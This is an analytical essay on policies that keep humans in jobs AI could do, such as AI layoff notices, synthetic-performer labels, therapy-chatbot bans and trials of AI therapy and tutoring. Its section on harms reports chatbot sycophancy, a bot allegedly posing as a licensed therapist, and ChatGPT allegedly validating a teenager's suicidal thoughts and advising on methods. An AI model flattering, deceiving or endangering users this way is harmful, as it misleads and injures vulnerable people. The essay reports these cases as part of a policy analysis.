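Governments can also require employers to disclose when AI leads to job cuts and hope that publicity restrains them. California employers with at least 75 staff already had to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days. SB 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, also requires them to disclose whether AI caused the layoffs, according to the Governor of California.

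The bill was originally much stronger. The California Senate's *SB 951* (2026) describes the March version, which required employers to give 90 days' notice and barred them from dismissing the affected workers in the meantime. It also required employers to notify the government when they stopped hiring because of AI. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that by June the notice period had fallen to 60 days and applied only to layoffs caused "in whole" by automation. Almost any employer could have avoided the requirement by naming a second cause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* describes a better version, which also covered layoffs that AI had caused in substantial part and put the notice requirement in the existing layoff law.

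The loss of the hiring notice is the biggest weakness. Anthropic's interviews suggested that companies that adopt AI tend to hire fewer people rather than dismiss anyone, and a company that leaves 50 vacancies unfilled does not have to give notice under a law about layoffs. As a partial substitute, SB 951 directs the state's employment department to study how AI affects hiring, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the bill.

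Employers may not be candid about layoffs either. New York added a question about automation to its layoff form in March 2025, and for most of the following year none of the roughly 160 companies that filed a notice answered yes. Some probably had other reasons for the layoffs, but few employers will volunteer that software replaced their staff if nobody checks and the admission brings only bad publicity. A state could compare the notices with what the same companies told investors about savings from AI.

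### Labels for synthetic performers

Labels are aimed at customers, who can respond by buying something else. SB 1050, another of California's 2026 laws, requires a clear disclosure in advertisements that prominently include a synthetic performer, meaning a digital human made at least partly with generative AI who isn't recognisable as any real person. New York passed a similar law in 2025. Tobey and colleagues note that California's law covers audio-only advertisements, such as radio ads with a synthetic voice, while New York's does not.

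Suppose an advertiser saves $20,000 by using a synthetic model in a campaign that earns $1 million in profit. The label changes the decision only if it drives away enough customers to cut that profit by more than 2%, which may well not happen with a mattress ad. If the label would cut profit that much, the advertiser has a reason to hide it, and New York's penalty for a first violation is just $1,000.

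The definition also leaves a loophole. An advertiser could pay a real model a small fee for her likeness and generate the whole campaign from it. The generated figure wouldn't count as a synthetic performer because viewers could recognise the model, even though she never posed for the campaign. Other laws require her consent, so she would have some bargaining power, but the photographer and the make-up artist would still lose the work.

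### Do buyers pay more for human work?

People can label what humans made instead of making companies label AI. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books. It allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling, and relies mainly on the author's word. Not By AI, a badge for websites and other creative work, is for work that is at least 90% human-made. Both are cheap, but dishonest authors can use them just as easily, and detecting AI text is unreliable. If buyers learn that some marks are false, they will stop paying extra for the honest ones too.

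Some buyers value human work enough to pay for it. In experiments published in 2015, Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found that people paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. In a 2021 paper, Armin Granulo and colleagues found that people preferred human to robotic labour more strongly for products with symbolic value, which reflect something about their owner. Many participants in Rubin and colleagues' experiments chose to wait for a human.

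The preference seems weaker where people want the product for its function. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a large online image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated work. Buyers gained from the wider choice, but the new images crowded out those of artists who didn't use AI. Customers who needed a picture for a brochure apparently saw little reason to pay for a human's effort.

None of this evidence shows what people would pay for a human counsellor, teacher or nurse over many years, and the premium would have to be large. Employing the counsellor costs $59 more per session than running the AI, and clients have to cover at least that difference. If competition pushes the price of an AI session down to $5, she stays in work only if enough clients will pay $64 or more, nearly thirteen times as much. Some of the people who chose a human's reply in Wenger and colleagues' studies,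 where the choice was free, would surely change their minds at these prices.

A human-made mark could therefore support a smaller profession that serves people who can afford it. It would work better for live services than for books, because a client in the room with a counsellor can see that the counsellor is human without a certificate.

### Comparing the instruments

These instruments differ in who pays for them, how easily a company can get round them and what the remaining human does:

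| Instrument | Who pays | Easiest way round it | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labour and equipment | Taxpayers, or firms that buy equipment | Rent AI from abroad | Some employment, in no particular role |
| Higher insurance payments for human sessions | Taxpayers and people with insurance | Bill a brief appearance as a session | Presence, if the insurer defines it well |
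| NEWS Act credit | The state | Have journalists edit AI's stories | Jobs and some checking |
| Writers' and actors' contracts | Studios | Hire outside the union, or use wholly synthetic performers | Pay, credit and consent |
| Nurse-to-patient ratios | Hospitals and whoever funds them | Change who counts as a nurse on the ward | Presence, and time to check |
| Notice of AI layoffs | Employers, very little | Name another cause, or stop hiring | Nothing directly |
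| Labels on synthetic performers | Advertisers, very little | License a real person's likeness | Nothing directly |
| Human-made marks | Buyers | Lie | Whatever buyers will pay for |

The cheapest measures leave the decision to keep a human in the role almost entirely to the employer or the customer. They may still be worth having for the information they produce, particularly if a government later has to decide whether to pay for stronger ones.

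None of the eight measures makes a named person answerable for the work, except where it relies on someone who already holds a licence. A nurse can lose her licence for neglecting a patient, but a nurse-to-patient ratio doesn't create that duty. The NEWS Act requires an outlet to carry liability insurance and publish a corrections policy, which makes the outlet answerable but not any individual reporter.

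The instruments also differ in whether they weaken over time. A $15,000 credit matters less each year if AI gets cheaper and readers mind it less, and a union's bargaining power may decline for the same reason. A staffing ratio doesn't depend on the price or quality of the software, so the ward with 30 patients would still need six nurses if the AI were free. The hospital would then have a stronger reason to lobby for a change in the ratio, though.

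## What do people lose when a human is required?

If a law allows only human therapists to provide therapy and no therapist in a town has an opening, people looking for therapy there get none. Software would be better for them if it helped at all, so the case against such laws depends on how scarce therapists are and how well AI works without one.

### How scarce are therapists and teachers?

In August 2024, the US Health Resources and Services Administration estimated that 122 million Americans, over a third of the population, lived in areas with too few mental health professionals. For a study published in 2023, researchers contacted 948 psychiatrists in five states and found that only 18.5% could see a new patient. The median wait was 67 days for an in-person appointment and 43 days for a video appointment.

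TechNet, a technology trade group, used the shortage to argue against SB 903, the California therapy bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. It warned of shortages in every county and a "clinician bottleneck" (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*).

Hiring alone won't soon close the gap in mental health care. A researcher behind the chatbot Therabot, quoted by Theravive, said there are about 1,600 Americans with anxiety or depression for every mental health provider. A therapist who holds 25 sessions a week for 48 weeks, and sees each client ten times, can treat 120 people a year. If only a quarter of the 1,600 wanted treatment, that would be 400 people, and she could treat fewer than a third of them. Note-taking software that let her see 23% more clients would raise her total to 148.

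Schools are short of people too. UNESCO estimated in 2024 that the world would need 44 million more teachers by 2030. In 2025, the Learning Policy Institute counted at least 411,500 US teaching posts, about one in eight, that were vacant or held by someone without full certification. But when an American school can't find a teacher, it usually enlarges its classes or hires someone less qualified, so pupils still have an adult teaching them. A person who can't find a therapist may have nobody, so people lose more from a strict human requirement in therapy than in schools.

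### Does AI therapy work?

The best-known test is the Therabot trial of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). Users' depression symptoms fell by 51%, as already mentioned. Their anxiety symptoms fell by 31% and their concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Fast Feed's *The first trial of generative AI therapy*.

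Those percentages overstate the chatbot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale among users and by 4.2 points among those waiting. Therabot therefore accounts for a little under half of its users' improvement, which is still a substantial benefit.

The Therabot trial shows that Therabot is better than waiting, which is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise wait. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) introduced the trial as evidence that AI can match or beat human clinicians, but the trial can't show that because none of the participants saw a human therapist as part of it.

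People also monitored Therabot's users. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post from a company in the field, reports that staff stepped in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct medical advice the chatbot should not have given.

A smaller British trial found no benefit from giving a chatbot to people waiting for therapy on the National Health Service. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, researchers randomly assigned 76 patients to use the chatbot Wysa while they waited or just to wait. Depression scores changed by about 2.6 points in both groups. Thirty patients dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but one chatbot's results can't be assumed to hold for another.

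### How does it compare with human therapy?

A much larger trial in Israel included therapy with a human. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with an AI platform called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.2 points more than group therapy did, on a 21-point scale.

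The human therapy in this comparison was weak. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports on what appears to be the same trial, with 977 students. Average anxiety in the therapy groups rose from 7.5 to 8.7, almost exactly as it did on the waiting list, so the therapy did nothing for anxiety. Among Kai's users, anxiety fell by 0.9 points. Each therapy group had about 20 students and one psychologist, which left about four and a half minutes per student in a 90-minute session. On depression, the difference between Kai and group therapy was too small to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

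The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to HCPLive (2026). Shoshani advised readers to interpret the anxiety result "cautiously". Anxiety often spikes late at night, when Kai was available and a weekly group was not. Licensed clinicians also reviewed high-risk conversations and could contact the student, so Kai wasn't working entirely alone. A comparison with individual counselling would be more informative, and the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), shows that the researchers planned one.

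A Chinese trial separated the effect of having a human counsellor from the effect of knowing that the counsellor is human. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), 90 young adults received four weeks of text therapy from a chatbot, the same therapy from trained undergraduates, or no therapy. Researchers told everyone in therapy that their therapist was an AI. Neither therapy reduced anxiety significantly more than no therapy, but people who had unknowingly talked to a human felt they had benefited much more than those who had talked to the chatbot. The label can't explain this difference, since both groups were told the same thing. The chatbot's age may explain it, because it ran on GPT-3.5, which was already dated when the trial took place in 2024.

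AI does better when clinicians grade transcripts. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), 22 clinicians scored sessions without knowing who had conducted them. They rated language models with added software from Limbic, the company that ran the study, above licensed therapists. This is good evidence that AI can conduct a competent session, but it doesn't show whose clients recover. Quality varies between systems. PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* describes a chatbot that reached the minimum standard of competence in only 30 of 65 sessions.

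A good therapy chatbot, then, is probably better than nothing for adults with mild or moderate problems. These trials don't show that it matches a competent therapist who sees the same client every week for months. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these trials with better ones, so people who lose access to AI today may lose more than the trials suggest.

### What AI tutors achieve

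The evidence for AI tutoring is stronger in some respects, because one of the best trials compared it with good human teaching. In a study published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard had 194 physics students take one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class from instructors using well-tested methods. Students typically learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson, and in less time. But these were motivated university students, the experiment covered only two lessons, and the teachers had written the tutor's instructions and supplied worked solutions.

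A badly designed AI tutor can do harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those given an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without it, apparently because they had let it solve the problems for them. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

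The most relevant result for places short of teachers comes from a World Bank trial in Nigeria. Pupils who used an AI chatbot in teacher-guided after-school sessions for six weeks scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than pupils outside the programme on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Some of the gain may have come from the extra hours, and the teachers may have been essential. The trial is much stronger evidence for giving teachers AI than for doing without teachers.

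### Harms that trials can miss

A chatbot can make people feel better by agreeing with them when it shouldn't, a tendency called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot too flattering. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its replies more highly.

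User satisfaction is weak evidence that a chatbot is helping. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most users surveyed found their conversations helpful, and 11% reported bad experiences, such as feeling misunderstood or noticing sycophancy. Users who didn't notice the sycophancy would have counted as satisfied. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) cites research in which general-purpose chatbots reassured people too much and gave advice too soon, while therapists asked people to say more.

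Dependence is harder to judge. In the Israeli trial, the loneliest students spent 124 minutes a week with Kai, about twice as long as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell more. Their heavier use could be a benefit or the start of a problem, and a three-month follow-up is too short to tell. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT with nearly 1,000 people, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

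The most serious allegations concern people in crisis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes several lawsuits in its analysis of SB 903. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had told him it was a licensed therapist. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on suicide methods. Products sold for therapy can also fail. When Stanford researchers tested several in 2025, some treated a question that hinted at suicide as a request for facts.

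Human therapy also harms some patients. In a British survey of more than 14,000 patients, published in 2016, about one in 20 reported lasting bad effects from psychological treatment. This survey and the chatbot survey measured different things, so comparing their figures can't show which is safer. But human therapy is worth allowing despite the harm it does, so an AI doesn't have to be harmless to be worth allowing either.

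### Where do people go after a ban?

Neither Character.AI nor ChatGPT is mainly a therapy product, so a law on therapy services might not have protected Setzer or Raine. The case of Ash suggested that such a law could even increase the danger by pushing users towards general chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada, so these laws now affect many more people than they did in 2025.

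The Associated Press's reports from Illinois don't cover where users went after Slingshot withdrew Ash, so the claim that the law pushed them towards ChatGPT is a plausible guess. Some may instead have found a therapist or stopped looking for help.

The history of Woebot makes the guess more plausible. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot that relied on prewritten replies, had about 1.5 million app users. The company closed the app in 2025, which the committee attributes to difficulties with FDA authorisation and competition from language models such as ChatGPT, which needed no authorisation. Woebot left the market while less cautious products grew, although no state had banned any of them.

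Suppose a ban takes an app away from 100 people, of whom ten find a therapist, 60 turn to a general chatbot and 30 get no help. If the other 90 are somewhat worse off, each of the ten has to gain nine times as much as each of the 90 loses for the gains to equal the losses. But if the app did no better than Wysa seemed to do in the British trial, the 90 lose very little and the ban may be worthwhile.

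What people lose also depends on how much worse a general chatbot is than a therapy chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot, and found no significant differences between the groups in depression or anxiety. The pilot study was too small to detect modest differences. If its result is roughly right, people who switch to a general chatbot lose little of the treatment's benefit, and the greater risk is losing safeguards such as clinicians who review flagged conversations.

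Some states are adding protections for people who use general chatbots. A 2025 California law, SB 243, requires companion chatbot platforms to have procedures for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. In October 2026 New York enacted restrictions on how chatbots may behave with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). A state that bans AI therapy without such rules leaves out general chatbots, which are the larger part of the market.

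### Do these laws protect the public or the profession?

The sponsors of SB 903 were the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, the California Psychological Association, the California Behavioral Health Association and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. All four represent people or organisations that could lose work to AI therapy.

They said their aim was to protect patients. The committee quotes the psychologists and family therapists as saying that AI tools "cannot reliably identify or respond to crises". In a press release from the California State Senate, the head of the psychologists' association added that chatbots lack accountability and human connection. The argument about crises depends on how good the software is, and the sponsors' own list of "AI Therapists" included Therabot, which had already done well in a randomised trial.

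The bill's exception for FDA-approved chatbots is evidence against a purely selfish motive, because a profession that only wanted to keep out competitors would be unlikely to let a federal agency admit them. But the FDA had not yet approved any such chatbot, so the sponsors gave up nothing at the time by including the exception.

The opponents, including TechNet and the online health companies Teladoc Health and TimelyCare, had interests too. The state's hospital and medical associations, which also wanted changes, argued that licensing laws already prohibit AI from delivering psychotherapy. If they are right, the bill's main effect would have been on how clinics use AI.

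Both sides had something to gain, so research on licensing's effects is more useful than speculation about motives. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that licensed workers earn about 18% more than comparable unlicensed workers, which could reflect better work or less competition. Kleiner and other colleagues later found that when states let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision, the price of a child's check-up fell by 3% to 16%, with no detectable rise in infant deaths. But licensing can also save lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that deaths among mothers fell by around 7% when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century.

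The difference may reflect how dangerous the unlicensed alternative was. Many early midwives had no training, while nurse practitioners already had a great deal. If so, a law requiring a human therapist is easier to defend for someone with psychosis, whom an AI might lead further into delusion, than for a student who wants breathing exercises before an exam. None of this research tested software, and the same program can be safe for the student but dangerous for the person with psychosis.

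Defenders of the profession also reply that future patients matter too. New therapists learn by treating people, often starting with the milder cases that AI is most likely to take. California requires marriage and family therapists to spend at least 1,750 hours counselling clients before they qualify. A trainee who sees clients for 17 hours a week needs about two years. If AI took enough of those clients to leave her with ten hours a week, she would need more than three. The state could then run short of people able to treat the severe cases that AI handles badly, or to judge whether AI is treating the others well.

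This is a real loss, but banning AI is a poor way to prevent it. As long as therapists are turning clients away, trainees are unlikely to run out of people to treat, but they may lack a clinic willing to pay and supervise them. A state could fund training positions, perhaps by taxing AI therapy companies, while patients keep using the software.

### Who gets the human?

Requiring a human can price out poor people. In the earlier example, a session costs $60 with a counsellor and $1 with an AI. Someone who can spend $300 a year can therefore afford five sessions with a counsellor, or an AI session on most days. A ban on AI counselling would leave her with only the five sessions, while a richer client who sees a counsellor every week would lose nothing.

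Without a requirement, however, poor people could lose the human help they have now. A public clinic with $60,000 can buy 1,000 sessions with a counsellor or 60,000 with an AI. If it chose the AI, its managers could truthfully report that they had ended the waiting list, even if nobody on the list had wanted a chatbot. Private patients would still see people, and human therapy could become a luxury.

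Some wealthy families already pay for schooling that combines software with time spent with adults. Alpha School, an American private chain that charges tens of thousands of dollars a year at many of its campuses, teaches academic subjects through software for about two hours a day. Adults called guides spend the rest of the day with the children on projects and other activities. A poorer district that copied only the software would save a lot of money but leave out much of what those parents are paying for.

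Governments could address both dangers by letting people choose AI while barring institutions from choosing it for them. American regulators already require many health insurers to have enough therapists that patients can see one without travelling too far or waiting too long. Regulators could specify that an AI doesn't count as a therapist under these rules, and that a patient who tries one keeps her place in the queue for a person. Patients could then use a chatbot while they wait without giving their insurer a reason to cancel their appointment.

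### Rules that cost less

Supervised AI can let scarce staff help more people without replacing them. In a 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi, 165 pupils in five British secondary schools got help with mathematics by text. An AI drafted messages, and human tutors approved 76% of the drafts with almost no changes. Pupils who had this help later solved 66% of problems on the next topic, compared with 61% of those whose tutors wrote everything themselves. The trial was small, but pupils did no worse when humans supervised an AI, which is the arrangement many laws call for.

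A therapist with 25 weekly sessions could similarly care for 100 people instead of 25 if an AI ran exercises between appointments and she met each client every four weeks. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* suggests dividing the work so that, for instance, the AI gathers symptoms and history while the therapist judges when a client's account is unreliable. Each client would get a quarter of the time her current clients get, which would be worse for the 25 she already sees every week but better for the 75 who see nobody. She could also keep weekly sessions for those who need them most and take on somewhat fewer new clients.

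Another option is to exempt places with too few therapists. Official shortage areas are home to 122 million Americans, so this exemption would cover more than a third of the population. It would also treat two people with equally long waits differently if they lived on opposite sides of a county line, and it could reduce the pressure on states to send therapists to shortage areas. An exemption based on each person's wait would be fairer. If nobody could offer a patient an appointment within, say, 14 days, a clinic could offer the patient supervised AI until somebody did.

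Legislators could also make the law expire after two or three years unless they renew it. This suits a subject where evidence dates quickly. The Chinese trial, for example, appeared in 2026 but tested a model from 2023. However, an effective safeguard could lapse because legislators ran out of time or a lobbyist persuaded them not to renew it. For treatment of psychosis or suicidal patients, it would be safer to require a review by a fixed date but keep the rule in force until legislators vote to change it.

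Researchers have to start collecting evidence for a review before the law takes effect. They could recruit 500 users of a therapy app a month before a ban and ask them six months later what they were using instead and how they were doing. If 60% had moved to a general chatbot, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The next state to pass such a law could fund this study very cheaply.
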